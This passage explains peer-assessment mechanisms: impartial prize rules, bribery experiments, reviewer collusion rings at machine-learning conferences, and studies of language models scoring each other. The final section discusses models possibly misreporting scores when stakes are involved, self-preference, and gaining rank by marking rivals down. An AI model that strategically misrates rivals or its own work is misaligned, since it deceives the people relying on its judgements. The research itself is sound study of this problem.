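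Letting the number of prizes vary also helps. *Impartial nomination correspondences* (Tamura and Ohseto, 2014) proposes a rule that rewards some runners-up. Whoever gets the most nominations wins, and if several contestants tie, they all win. A contestant who is one nomination behind a single leader also wins, provided that this contestant nominated the leader. Such a runner-up could otherwise have forced a tie by nominating someone else, so the extra prize removes the incentive to do so. With at least four contestants, this rule meets both of the demands that the single-prize rules could not meet together. However, it can award many prizes. For example, if five people each nominate the next person in a circle, all five win.

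An organiser who can't afford extra prizes can sometimes withhold the prize instead. Olckers and Walsh explain that giving the prize only to someone with more than half of the nominations is impartial, because two people can't both pass that mark. But when there are many good candidates, often nobody gets more than half.

### Dividing a sum among colleagues

Colleagues who share a bonus face a different problem, because each can receive any fraction of it. *Impartial division of a dollar* (de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, 2008) describes a method in which each person reports only how the others' shares should compare with one another. A person's report does not affect their own share, and if all the reports fit a single division, the organiser uses it.

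Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara earned £600 from a project, and everyone agrees that they contributed in the ratio 3:2:1. The organiser can work out Ana's share from what the other two say:

> **Ana's share = 1 ÷ (1 + Ben's contribution relative to Ana's, according to Cara + Cara's contribution relative to Ana's, according to Ben)**

Cara puts Ben's contribution at two-thirds of Ana's, and Ben puts Cara's at one-third of Ana's. Ana's share is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3 + 1/3), or one-half, which is £300. The same method gives Ben £200 and Cara £100.

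If Ana falsely reports that Ben and Cara contributed equally, she still gets £300, but Ben's payment falls to about £171 and Cara's rises to £120, leaving about £9 unallocated. If Ana received the £9, she would profit from lying. Giving leftover money to Ben or Cara would instead reward them for creating a discrepancy themselves. De Clippel and colleagues prove that no method for three people has all the properties they want.

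With a fourth colleague, the organiser can solve the problem by calculating the first three shares without the fourth person's reports and giving that person whatever remains. Nobody's report then affects their own share. To avoid favouring one person, the organiser can repeat the calculation with each colleague in the fourth role and average the results. Spliddit, an online tool for fair division, has used the method of de Clippel and colleagues to divide credit for joint projects, but Olckers and Walsh found no study of how well it prevents manipulation there.

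### What impartiality leaves untouched

Ana's false report cost Ben £29 and gained Cara £20, at no cost to Ana. So a friend of Cara's, or someone who resented Ben, would still have a reason to make such a report. The students in the envelope experiment marked each other down even when they gained nothing by it, and an impartial rule would probably not have changed that.

A partition can help with favouritism, but only if the organiser knows who is close to whom and can put them in the same group. Friends in the same group don't judge each other, and Aziz and colleagues point out that they can't improve their chances by colluding either. In a small field, there may be too many friendships to fit inside separate groups. In Amravati, most business owners had a relative or close friend in their own small group.

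Friends in different groups can still both gain by praising each other, even though neither can affect their own chance alone. Alon and colleagues show that even if a rule only has to withstand pairs of colluders, in the worst case it can do barely better than picking the winners at random.

Impartial rules also give assessors no reason to read the other bids closely. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, cite research on hiring in which reviewers put in less effort under an impartial rule. They argue that organisers should find out how much manipulation there is before deciding whether preventing it is worth the loss.

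### Testing a whole contest for manipulation

Stelmakh and colleagues designed a statistical test to detect manipulation in contests where each person ranks a few competitors. The test assumes that an honest assessor's ranking does not depend on her own entry, while a dishonest assessor chooses a ranking that helps her entry.

The organiser compares the final position of each assessor's entry with the average position it would have reached if she had ranked the same competitors at random. If her entry finished sixth and would have finished seventh on average, her ranking helped her by one place. This could be luck, so the organiser adds up the gains of all the assessors and repeats the calculation many times with the entries reassigned. Each time, the organiser keeps every ranking the same but randomly assigns each assessor another entry that she did not review. If the real total is more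 favourable than at least 95% of the reassigned totals, the organiser concludes that some assessors manipulated their rankings.

If everyone is honest, the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. This guarantee holds only if the organiser assigns entries to assessors at random and honest errors are unrelated to the assessor's own work. The second condition may fail among specialists. A researcher who sincerely believes her own method is best may rank rival methods low, which could look like cheating.

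To see how people cheat, Stelmakh and colleagues invited students in a graduate artificial intelligence course at Carnegie Mellon University to play a game, and 55 completed it. Each player had a value from 1 to 20, learned the values of four others and ranked them. The researchers told the students to try to improve their own final positions by misreporting. In the first four rounds, the students played against computer players that always ranked honestly, and in the fifth they played against each other.

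Many students cheated badly in the first round, when half of those whose strategy the researchers could identify reversed the true order. This gains nothing on average, because weak players who do it promote their closest competitors. By the fourth round, 96% had found the better method of ranking the players furthest from their own value first and those closest to it last. For example, a player with a value of 10 would rank players with values of 16, 12, 7 and 2 in the order 2, 16, 7, 12.

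The researchers then repeatedly drew 20 of the students, one for each role in the game, and ran the test on their rankings. They ran it both with and without the true ranking of the players, which in a real course might come from an instructor's marks.

| Round | Opponents | Manipulation detected with the true ranking | Detected without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest computer players | 61% | 17% |
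| 2 | Honest computer players | 57% | 2% |
| 3 | Honest computer players | 87% | 16% |
| 4 | Honest computer players | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | Other students | 9% | 8% |

Almost every student was lying in every round, yet without the true ranking, the test missed manipulation at least 83% of the time. It can detect only lies that succeed, as measured against the other rankings available. When everyone lies, a lie designed to beat honest opponents often fails, so the test finds nothing even though the combined ranking may be badly wrong.

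The true ranking solves this by showing whether each lie would have worked against honest people. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute the low figure for the fifth round to an unlucky assignment of players, and the test did better in simulations with new assignments. The ranking doesn't have to be perfect, since the test still worked in simulations where the outside judge reversed the order of two players who were three points apart about a quarter of the time.

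An organiser without outside marks could combine the results of several contests, such as successive years of the same course. The test cannot identify which individuals cheated, so it can help decide whether to change the rules but not whom to punish.

### Spot checks and trimmed means

To deter individuals from manipulating their reports, an organiser needs to check those reports directly. Olckers and Walsh describe a scheme for large courses in which the instructor marks a few assignments and makes sure every student grades some of them. The students don't know which ones the instructor has marked, so they have to grade every assignment they're given carefully.

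Suppose each student grades five assignments, one of which the instructor has also marked. A student who marks down one strong rival has a one-in-five chance of being caught. If the lie gains her 2 marks, the penalty has to exceed 10 marks to deter her:

> **Penalty needed > gain from lying ÷ chance of being caught**

Unlike an impartial rule, the threat of a large penalty for failing a spot check works against favouritism, collusion and carelessness as well as sabotage. But the penalty would also fall on honest students who misjudged the checked assignment. If the instructor allows a margin of error, a dishonest student can lie within it. Spot checks don't work where no expert can say what the right mark is, as with many grant proposals.

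A trimmed mean, which requires no ground truth, drops the highest and lowest scores for each entry and averages the rest. If eight reviewers give a proposal 7 out of 9 and a rival gives it 1, the ordinary average is 6.3. Dropping the 1 and one of the 7s restores it to 7, so the rival's score has no effect. But if two of the nine reviewers are rivals who give it a 1, one of those scores survives and the trimmed average falls to 6.1. Trimming also does little about a rival who gives 5 instead of 7 when honest scores range from 4 to 8, and it can discard the score of an honest reviewer who alone has spotted a serious flaw.

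### The Volkswagen Foundation trial

The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, used a trimmed mean in a trial that let applicants review each other's proposals in a programme for new ideas in the humanities and cultural studies. *Applicants as Reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the trial for the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which helps funders run experiments.

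All 140 proposals went through two processes. In one, 323 applicants each reviewed four or five competing proposals, so that every proposal received nine or ten reviews. In the other, the foundation's staff shortlisted 70 proposals, and a panel discussed 42 of them. Ten proposals qualified on the applicants' scores and the panel selected eleven, but only three were on both lists. The foundation funded all 18.

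Two random selections of this size would share 0.8 proposals on average, so sharing three is better than chance but not by much. The applicants and the panel agreed more closely about which proposals were serious contenders. RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes* reports that eight of the applicants' ten choices reached the panel's final stage, compared with 30% of all proposals.

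The applicants' choices also depended heavily on who reviewed which proposals. The evaluators drew 500 random samples from the reviews to simulate different reviewers. On average, 5.49 of the ten selected proposals were selected again. Stafford (2025), one of the evaluators, reported in a talk that no proposal won in every sample and 74% won in at least one. If a second round of applicant reviews would have confirmed only five or six of the ten, an overlap of three with a panel is less surprising.

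Published accounts of the trial differ on why scores varied. Stafford attributes 19% of the variation to differences between proposals and 9% to differences between reviewers, while the abstract of *Applicants as reviewers* gives 9% for proposals and 20% for reviewers. In both accounts, about 71% of the variation came from neither source.

The foundation's trimmed mean and large number of reviews limited how much any one rival could manipulate the result. The panel had its own money, so an applicant whose rivals treated her unfairly still had another chance. But Stafford's outline of the process doesn't include separate pools, and applicants who reviewed direct competitors could in principle have improved their own chances by marking those competitors down.

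The ten winning proposals received at most ten reviews each, so at most 100 applicants reviewed a winner. More than two-thirds of the applicants therefore had no chance to mark one down. But they couldn't know in advance which proposals would win, so they might have marked down strong ones anyway.

There is little evidence of what applicants did as reviewers. Applicants named gaming among their concerns in surveys, and Stafford reports "some evidence of gaming" from the interviews. One successful applicant said that "the pettiness is embedded within the process". Only ten of the 20 people the evaluators interviewed were applicants, and we can't tell from these remarks how many reviewers manipulated their scores or whether it changed any result. Still, 83% of applicants who won funding and 60% of those who did not felt positive about future calls of this kind.

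The trial was not designed to measure sabotage. Every applicant had a stake in every review, so the evaluators couldn't compare how the same people scored with and without a stake. The panel's choices don't provide ground truth, because a panel may disagree with honest applicants for good reasons. Stafford's figures imply that two honest reviewers' scores for the same proposal would often differ by a point or more on the nine-point scale, so a rival who took off one point would not have stood out. The test by Stelmakh and colleagues might have found a pattern across all the applicants, but its standard version requires random assignment, and the foundation matched proposals to reviewers. If it matched them by subject, applicants were especially likely to review work that resembled their own.

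## Side payments and collusion among assessors

An impartial rule stops contestants from gaining by their own reports, but they can still offer other assessors something in return for a favourable report. Suppose Ana and Ben have bids in separate pools and review each other. Ana could give Ben a bribe, which is a side payment in return for a report, such as £200 for a high score. She could instead offer him a high score in exchange for one from him. A collusion ring is a group of assessors who agree to raise each other's ratings.

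An official peer prediction formula should pay an assessor most for reporting what he thinks, whereas a bribe buys a high score whatever he thinks of the bid. Assessors may not see the difference, since they earn money from a report either way. Most of the Afghan employees in Fiorin's later interviews thought it wrong to report absent colleagues for money.

An exchange of favours enters the payoff formula through the assessor's own chance of winning. The rule prevents Ben's report from directly affecting his own bid, but Ana's promise makes her report about him depend on his report about her. An impartial rule can even make reports cheaper to buy, because a bribe then has to outweigh only the assessor's discomfort at lying, as with *a* in the three-person example.

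### Money in the envelope

Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen (2016), in *Bribery*, studied how a payment affects an assessor's judgement. They put participants at the University of California San Diego into groups of two workers and a referee. Each worker had ten minutes to write a joke about economists, and could put up to $5 for the referee in the envelope with the joke. The referee then chose a winner, who earned $10. The groups repeated this with jokes about psychologists before the workers learned who had won the first round.

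In one version, the referee kept the winner's bribe and returned the loser's. In the other, the referee kept both. A referee who only wants money has a reason to choose the higher bribe in the first version but not the second, while one who wants to return a kindness has a reason to do so in both.

The researchers later asked 752 other people, who knew nothing about the bribes, to judge the jokes. In the table, a joke counts as clearly better if at least 65% of these judges preferred it.

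| | Referee keeps only the winner's bribe | Referee keeps both bribes |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe | $2.80 | $0.90 |
| Envelopes without a bribe | 26% | 66% |
| Higher bribe won | 86% | 64% |
| Clearly better joke won | 57% | 90% |
| Clearly better joke won when the bribes differed | 45% | 100% |

When the two bribes were equal, the better joke won about 80% of the time in both versions, so referees could recognise a good joke. They stopped picking it when the worse one earned them more money. Gneezy and colleagues conclude that greed, not a wish to reciprocate, made the bribes work.

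Another version of the experiment suggests that referees did feel some gratitude. The workers wrote no jokes, so the referee could choose either worker without misjudging anyone's work. Referees kept both bribes but still chose the more generous worker 94% of the time. In the payoff formula, the discomfort of a false judgement seems to have counted for more than gratitude but less than a few dollars.

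That order is less certain than the effect of greed. Each of the two main versions had only 20 referees. Most envelopes in the second were empty, so few pairs of bribes differed. The higher bribe's 64% success rate is not reliably above chance, but gratitude may still have had a modest effect.

Referees also rated each joke from 0 to 10, though these ratings had no consequences. The correlation between their ratings and the independent judges' was 0.51 when referees kept both bribes, but 0.15 when they kept only the winner's. Some referees may have justified their choice afterwards or persuaded themselves that the joke with the larger bribe was funnier. People who come to believe the opinion they were bribed to give feel little discomfort in reporting it, and paying them to be honest would not correct their opinion.

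Self-persuasion should be harder when quality is easy to measure. In another version, the workers named the colours words appeared in, and the referee received sheets with one dot for each correct answer. Even though the referee kept only the winner's bribe, the clearly better worker won 83% of the time, compared with 57% in the joke task. The two tasks differ in other ways, but the result supports the idea that assessors find it easier to misjudge subjective work.

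Gneezy and colleagues repeated the main comparison at a market in Shillong, India, where 120 shoppers each tasted two pineapples. Without bribes, 77.5% chose the pineapple that the experimenters had found tastier. With bribes, the seller of that pineapple offered 10 rupees and the other seller offered 20. The share choosing the tastier pineapple was 35% when shoppers could keep only the money from the seller they chose. It was 67.5% when they kept both payments, which is not reliably different from the share without bribes.

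A briber who can't see how a referee scored has to make the payment depend on the result. This is easy with a single referee, because a win shows that the referee gave the promised score. But suppose nine people review a bid in secret, and the applicant promises each of them £100 if she wins. If one reviewer's score changes the result one time in ten, lying raises that reviewer's expected payment by only £10, yet the applicant could owe £900. Secret reports and large panels therefore make bribery more expensive, though secrecy may also make sabotage easier.

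The referees were not contestants, so they were more like assessors under an impartial rule. The workers could not pay each other. A contestant who sells a report may also reduce her own chance of winning, so the experiment doesn't show what she would charge.

### Outbidding the briber

An organiser might try to pay more for accuracy than anyone can gain from a false report. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, by Wüthrich, York and Parkes, analyses when this works. In their example, a city asks experts how likely an extreme storm is within five years, and spends on flood barriers in proportion to their average answer. Some experts have ties to construction companies and want the city to spend more. Others own property that would lose value if a barrier were built nearby. The city pays the experts for accuracy once it knows whether the storm happened.

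If the experts themselves have a stake in the decision, no finite budget removes manipulation entirely. Suppose that overstating the risk by *x* percentage points earns an expert £10*x* from the extra construction and costs her £*x*² in expected accuracy payments. She profits most by overstating it by 5 points, which earns £50 and costs £25. If the city pays ten times as much for accuracy, her most profitable overstatement falls to half a point, which earns £5 and costs £2.50. However much the city pays, a small enough lie is still profitable, because the cost shrinks faster than the gain as the lie gets smaller.

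Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no payment scheme or decision rule can reliably keep the distortion below a certain size. For the city's spending rule, that size follows this proportion:

> **Distortion of the decision ∝ (competing incentives ÷ budget) × (slope² ÷ number of assessors)**

The competing incentives are the experts' combined gain or loss from each pound of spending. The slope is how strongly spending responds to their average answer. The formula omits constants, so it gives only ratios. Doubling the budget halves the distortion, while doubling the slope quadruples it, because a steeper rule gives each expert more reason to lie and makes each lie change spending more. Wüthrich and colleagues also describe a payment scheme that comes close to this limit for a family of decision rules. It concentrates payments where the decision is most sensitive to reports.

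Ten times as many experts reduce the distortion to a tenth if the budget and the total competing incentives stay the same. In a peer mechanism, the total competing incentives may grow, because every additional assessor is also a contestant with a stake in the result. If these incentives grow tenfold along with the number of assessors and the budget stays fixed, the distortion does not change.

An organiser can also make the prize less sensitive to small changes in ratings. If the whole prize goes to the top-rated contestant, a small change can decide the winner when two contestants are nearly tied. A lottery like the one in Amravati reduces this sensitivity, but it also responds less to honest information.

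The result is different when the experts have no interest of their own and a rational outsider bribes them. A large enough budget then prevents manipulation completely because it makes bribery unprofitable. In the model, the briber promises an expert a share of the whole investment, including spending that would have happened without the bribe.

Suppose the city would spend £100 million if its experts reported honestly, and a construction company makes 5p of profit on each extra pound. The company promises an expert 0.1% of the city's total spending. If the accuracy payments are large enough that this bribe raises spending by only £1 million, the company gains £50,000 and pays the expert £101,000. A smaller bribe doesn't help, because it reduces the gain roughly in proportion. If the city had a fifth of the budget for accuracy payments, the same promise would raise spending by £5 million,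 and the company would gain £250,000 for a bribe of £105,000.

The budget needed grows in proportion to the briber's gain from each pound of spending and to the square of the slope, and it shrinks as the number of assessors grows. A contestant who promises reviewers money if she wins has a similar problem to the construction company's, since she too has to pay even when she would have won without their help.

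All of these results require an outcome that the organiser can observe later, such as the storm, and many peer mechanisms lack one. A funder never sees what the rejected projects would have achieved, and an employer never sees how the candidates it passed over would have done the job. Comparing reports with each other is a poor substitute, because a briber who buys several assessors can make their reports agree.

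### Rings and bribes in scientific reviewing

Large computer science conferences rely on authors to review one another's papers. Reviewers first "bid" by marking the papers they would like to review. Software then assigns papers using the bids and estimates of each reviewer's expertise. Bids help match papers with interested and knowledgeable reviewers, but they also let reviewers influence whose work they judge.

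In 2021 Michael Littman reported collusion rings of this kind in *Communications of the ACM*. His report prompted *Combating Collusion Rings Is Hard but Possible* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein, 2022), which studies how a conference can assign papers without creating a circle in which each reviewer judges the next one's work. Organisers have few ways to find a ring before the reviews arrive. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings from Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found that popular tools cannot reliably identify rings from bids alone.

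Outsiders have also tried to bribe reviewers. In November 2025, ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, learned that a software bug had exposed the names of authors and reviewers. Someone had copied and circulated the details of more than 10,000 papers, or 45% of the conference's papers. In its *Response to Security Incident*, ICLR reported that people who were neither authors nor reviewers had harassed and intimidated reviewers and offered bribes to several of them.

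ICLR froze the discussion, restored the reviews to their pre-discussion state, and gave every paper a new area chair, the official who recommends a decision. In a later retrospective, ICLR wrote that many of the reported cases of collusion, threats and harassment had come from outside its community. It banned the offenders who belonged to the community and rejected their papers. Both accounts show that people tried to buy reports, but neither gives the size of the bribes or the number of reviewers who accepted one, so we can't tell from them what the attempts achieved.

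The next reported scheme involved favours instead of money. In an August 2026 letter, AAAI (2026), which runs another large artificial intelligence conference, said it had evidence of authors discussing pacts to bid on each other's papers. Its software will no longer let two people review each other's papers in the main rounds of assignment if both bid to do so. It will also avoid other reciprocal pairs where it can, and organisers will check the reviews from any that remain. Penalties for arranging such reviews range from rejection of the offenders' papers to multi-year bans.

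### What a ring adds to sabotage

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, used a numerical model to study how collusion rings affect a conference. Every simulated researcher submits and reviews papers, each paper has four reviewers, and the conference accepts the top 27% in each field. Li and colleagues set the model's parameters using public statistics from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. They then let reviewers sabotage rivals by scoring their papers two levels too low, or collude by giving allies the top score.

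For every 1% of reviews that were dishonest, collusion changed 4.4% of the list of accepted papers, while sabotage changed only 0.7%. But sabotage did more damage to the scores, lowering their correlation with true quality by 0.20, while collusion barely affected that correlation. A few inflated scores can change which papers are accepted without making the scores as a whole much less informative.

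Rings also make sabotage more attractive. Normally, a saboteur who pushes a rival's paper out of the accepted list cannot choose who takes its place. Suppose that 100 rejected papers are equally likely to move up and one of them is hers. A successful act of sabotage then gives her a 1% chance of an extra acceptance. If she belongs to a ring of five, each with one paper among the 100, the ring's chance is 5%:

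> **Expected gain from one act of sabotage = k × q ÷ Q**

Here *k* is the number of ring members, *q* is the number of papers each member has among those that could move up, and *Q* is the total number of such papers. An act of sabotage is worth *k* times as much to the ring as to a saboteur acting for herself, but the risk of an audit is the same. This partly removes the protection that a large field gives.

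The multiplier assumes that members value an ally's acceptance as much as their own. If they value it half as much, a ring of five multiplies the value of sabotage by three instead of five.

Reviewers in the model also sabotaged more often when the stakes were higher. They did so 10% of the time when every researcher could submit three papers per round, and 61% of the time when researchers with higher past scores could submit more papers. Under the second rule, a low score did lasting damage to a rival, and the total value of the accepted papers fell by 13.5%, compared with 1.5% under the fixed limit.

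### Why a larger pool may not help

A ring can inflate a member's score only if an ally reviews the paper. Li and colleagues summarise the risk under random assignment in an exposure index:

> **Exposure = reviewers per paper × author's allies ÷ other reviewers in the pool**

Exposure is the expected number of allies among a paper's reviewers, and the chance of getting at least one can't be higher. In a ring of 20, each author has 19 allies. With four reviewers per paper and 10,000 people in the pool, the exposure is 4 × 19 ÷ 9,999, or 0.0076. An ally's top score changes the decision only for papers near the cutoff, which are about 31% of the papers that receive such a score. Collusion should therefore change the decision in the ring's favor for about 0.24% of its papers, and in the simulation the figure was 0.243%.

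Bidding removes this protection. If each ally bids for the paper and the conference grants each bid with a fixed probability, the number of other reviewers hardly matters, because the conference assigns the successful bidders before it fills the remaining places at random. The table shows the chance that at least one ally reviews a paper by a member of a 20-person ring, calculated from formulas that Li and colleagues prove.

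| Reviewers in the pool | Random assignment | Conference grants 30% of allies' bids |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | 7% | Over 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | Over 99% |

With these bids, collusion got an extra 71.0% of the papers from the 20-person ring in the pool of 10,000 accepted. This is close to the most it could add, since an average author would have about 27% of papers accepted anyway. The ring does so well because the conference grants an average of 5.7 of the 19 bids for each paper, more than enough to fill all four reviewer places with allies. For a ring of five with bids granted at the same rate, the extra share was 29.2%.

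The 30% rate is an assumption, but other simulations suggest that it is reasonable. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) finds that a simple bid on a partner's paper raises the chance of reviewing it from 0.3% to 31%. The rate was higher in *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), where colluders in a small simulated conference with 100 papers obtained 62 to 64% of the reviews they wanted.

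Random assignment may also protect conferences less than the figure for 10,000 reviewers suggests. AAAI matched 22,495 papers to 24,854 reviewers for its 2026 conference, but few of those reviewers could competently judge any given paper. If a paper's reviewers must come from a specialty of only 100 people, each member of a ring of five has about a 15% chance of getting an ally as a reviewer, even without bids. A larger conference lowers that chance only if it adds reviewers in the specialty.

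Zhou and colleagues compared simulated conferences that had the same papers and reviewers and differed only in whether some reviewers colluded. Even when everyone was honest, members of the groups that would later collude reviewed 28 to 30% of the papers they would later target, because they worked on similar topics. When they bid collusively, they reviewed 72 to 77% of those papers.

Organisers can limit the damage by capping each reviewer's chance of getting any particular paper. Li and colleagues calculate that a conference would have to grant less than 0.55% of the allies' bids to keep a 20-person ring from reaching more than 10% of its members' papers through bids. For a ring of five, the limit is 2.6%. Since organisers don't know who the allies are, a cap would also deny many honest reviewers the papers they know most about. Based on earlier research, Xing and Brian estimate that randomised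 assignment lowers the quality of the match between reviewers and papers by 5 to 15%.

In small pools of 50, combining scores with a trimmed mean removed 31% of a ring's advantage. Using fewer reviewers per paper saves effort but gives each colluding reviewer more influence. When Li and colleagues cut reviewers per paper from four to two in a conference with bidding, a five-person ring's gain rose from 30% of its papers to 46%.

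Once some researchers form rings, others have a reason to form larger ones. When rings of different sizes competed in the same field of 100 people, members of rings of up to five did worse than if nobody had colluded, while members of the 20-person ring did best. When simulated researchers could choose any number of allies, they allied with about half of their field, and the total value of the accepted papers fell by 35%. With a limit of five allies each, it fell by only 0.6%.

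These figures apply to researchers who calculate their advantage and always keep their promises. They show how strongly the assignment rules can affect a ring's success, but not how many real reviewers would join one.

### Deals between strangers

Colleagues may keep such promises because they trust each other. But Xing and Brian found people recruiting strangers as bidding partners on public social media, and asked why either side would keep its promise. Suppose an inflated review is worth £500 to the author who receives it and costs the reviewer £100 in effort and risk of punishment. The table shows what a reviewer ends up with.

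| | Partner inflates | Partner is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer inflates | £400 | −£100 |
| Reviewer is honest | £500 | £0 |

The reviewer is £100 better off being honest, whatever the partner does. Raising the value of an inflated review to £5,000 wouldn't change this, because the partner decides whether the reviewer receives one. If both can foresee this, neither has a reason to bid on the other's paper or even to look for a partner. Gneezy and colleagues' referees behaved similarly when they kept both bribes and mostly didn't repay the more generous worker with a false judgement.

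Xing and Brian argue that such deals survive because people expect to deal with each other again. Authors see the reviews of their own papers, so they know when an assigned partner has broken a promise. Major conferences have deadlines every two or three months, and members of a recruitment group can remember who cheated. If a broken promise ends the partnership for good, cooperation can last when:

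> **Weight on the next round ≥ cost of giving an inflated review ÷ value of receiving one**

This simplified version leaves out the small loss from using up a bid. The weight is mostly the chance that the partnership continues. In the example, it only has to be 20%.

The threshold falls when inflated reviews become easier to write. If a language model reduces the reviewer's cost from £100 to £20, a 4% weight is enough to sustain a deal. In Xing and Brian's simulation, the share of people who could sustain one rose from 68% with handwritten reviews to 92% with machine help. More reliable detection or heavier penalties raise the cost, and no partnership can last once the cost exceeds the value of an inflated review.

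In a simulated conference with 6,000 papers, a two-person deal raised the chance of acceptance by 3.2 percentage points. Collusion displaced 70 honest papers, while the average quality of the accepted papers hardly changed. Similarly, in the simulation by Zhou and colleagues, colluders scored their partners' papers about two points higher than honest reviewers did on a ten-point scale, but the 30 highest-scoring papers overlapped with an independent grader's top 30 almost as much as before. Researchers whose papers are displaced can lose a great deal without an organiser seeing any change in average quality.

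Randomised assignment can make these deals harder to sustain as well as less rewarding. When a conference grants few bids, someone whose partner doesn't review her paper can't tell whether the partner never bid or bid and lost. If she ends the deal after one failure, she will often drop a partner who did bid, but if she tolerates many failures, the partner can stop bidding and still collect favourable reviews. This uncertainty should matter most to strangers, since colleagues who already trust each other have less need to check.

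## How language models rate one another

AI developers now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to judge the work of other language models. The contestants in a peer mechanism can therefore be language models instead of people.

In the basic set-up, several models answer the same questions and then score each other's answers. *AGENTS-AS-PEERS* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) used 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model wrote 35 questions, answered all 420 and scored every answer from 1 to 10. Excluding self-scores, this gives 12 × 420 × 11 = 55,440 ratings. The models scored the answers three times: with names visible and answers in random order, with names hidden and answers in a fixed order, and with names hidden and answers in random order. The researchers based their ranking on the last of these.

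Suppose a model gives a rival's correct answer 4 out of 10. It may be unable to tell that the answer is correct, or it may be biased towards its own answers or those of a related model. What other models said about the question may have influenced it. Or it may be misreporting, which for a model can mean giving a different score than it would if nothing depended on the result.

Researchers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. They can check a model's ratings against an answer key to see whether it can judge, hide names to reduce bias, and hide the other models' contributions to remove their influence. To detect misreporting, they have to vary what the model stands to gain.

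### Telling good work from bad

Judging is hardest when there is no answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test kept only the judgements they held with strong confidence, which left 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate the figure for human experts at 77%.

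With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40 and 60% about 95% of the time, so the best model's score was about as high as guessing would usually produce. The models had no stake in either proposal, so their errors can't be sabotage.

A judge may not know the right answer even when one exists. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had four small models rate answers from three question sets on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers already knew which answers were right.

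| | Average rating of right answers | Average rating of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judges did not see the correct answer | 3.91 | 2.32 |
| Judges saw the correct answer | 4.90 | 1.60 |

Without seeing the correct answer, the judges gave right answers a 4 or 5 only 73% of the time. They also agreed poorly when rating the models' own written answers. Their agreement was 0.235, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. These judges are far weaker than today's leading models, which may separate right from wrong answers more clearly.

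Averages over many ratings are much more reliable than single ratings. Margalit and colleagues also had their 12 models rate each other on two sets of questions with known answers. A model's average score from its peers correlated at 0.90 with its accuracy on 264 questions about common misconceptions, and at 0.87 on 611 mathematics problems. The match was weaker for individual answers. One of the researchers rated 540 answers to the questions that the models had written, and these ratings correlated at 0.52 with the average peer scores.

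Both results can hold because averaging reduces random error. If each rating is off by about 2 points at random, one rating can't show whether an answer deserves a 6 or a 7. An average over 420 questions is off by 2 ÷ √420, or about 0.1 points, which is small enough to tell two models apart. The human rater also gave about 90% of the answers at least 7 out of 10, so there were few bad answers for the peers to find.

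Averaging does not remove errors that the judges share. If most of them overrate answers that sound confident, a model that sounds confident will score too highly no matter how many questions it answers.

*LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast among six older models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model ranked all six answers to a question, with names hidden and the order random. The researchers then combined the six rankings into the one that differed least from them overall. They compared the results with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

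The peers' ranking had an average correlation of 0.37 with the human ranking for single questions in a general test set. The correlation was much higher when the researchers averaged over all the questions in a set, ranging from 0.71 for Chinese exam questions to 0.94 for school mathematics. On school mathematics and creative writing, the peers ordered 14 of the 15 possible pairs of models as people did.

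The single-question figure probably understates how well the models judged, because Chatbot Arena ranks models on their answers in general, and the best model overall will not write the best answer to every question.

A peer ranking that agrees with human voters may still be a poor guide to which model is right most often. When the researchers ranked the six models by how many school mathematics problems each had solved, the correlation with the human ranking was only 0.32.

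### Their own answers and their own family

The six models ranked their own answers higher than their peers did in 16 of 18 comparisons, one for each model on each of three sets of questions.

Some of this apparent self-preference may be poor judgement. A model that ranked six answers at random would put its own at 3.5 on average, where 1 is best, which would overrate a weak model and underrate a strong one. On one set of mathematics questions, peers ranked Claude 3 Opus at 5.1 on average, while it ranked itself at 4.0. They ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 2.6, while it ranked itself at 3.2. Both models placed themselves closer to the middle than their peers did, as one would expect if they had trouble judging which answers were better.

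The newest version of GPT-4o in the study is a clearer case of self-preference. Its peers ranked it at 2.7, and it ranked itself higher, at 2.1, on the same questions. Random ranking would have given it a worse rank than its peers did.

With six judges, one biased ranking has a limited effect. Gao and colleagues found that leaving out every model's ranking of itself moved no model by more than about 0.3 of a place on these three sets of questions.

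Margalit and colleagues excluded self-ratings from the start, with good reason. On the questions about misconceptions, models' ratings of themselves correlated with their accuracy at only 0.54, compared with 0.90 for their peers' ratings. But the researchers point out that excluding self-ratings does not make the ranking impartial, because a model can still move up by marking down its competitors.

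Each model's score is the average of ratings from the 11 others. A judge that takes one point off every rival therefore gains 1/11 of a point, or 0.09 points, on each of them, because its own average doesn't change.

In the study, the models with the highest scores tended to be the harshest judges, with a correlation of −0.69 between a model's own score and the average score it gave to others. This doesn't show that they were acting strategically, because the rule rewards harshness whether or not it is strategic. The best model also never rates its own answers, so the answers it does rate are a little worse on average than those its rivals rate. When Margalit and colleagues adjusted for differences in harshness, no model moved by more than two places.

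Revealing the models' names raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Hiding the names may not remove this bias completely, since a judge may recognise its own style. The order of the answers may matter too. One model scored 0.39 points higher when its answers always came first than when the order was random. But the fixed order put no other model first, so the researchers can't separate the effect of position from an effect specific to that model.

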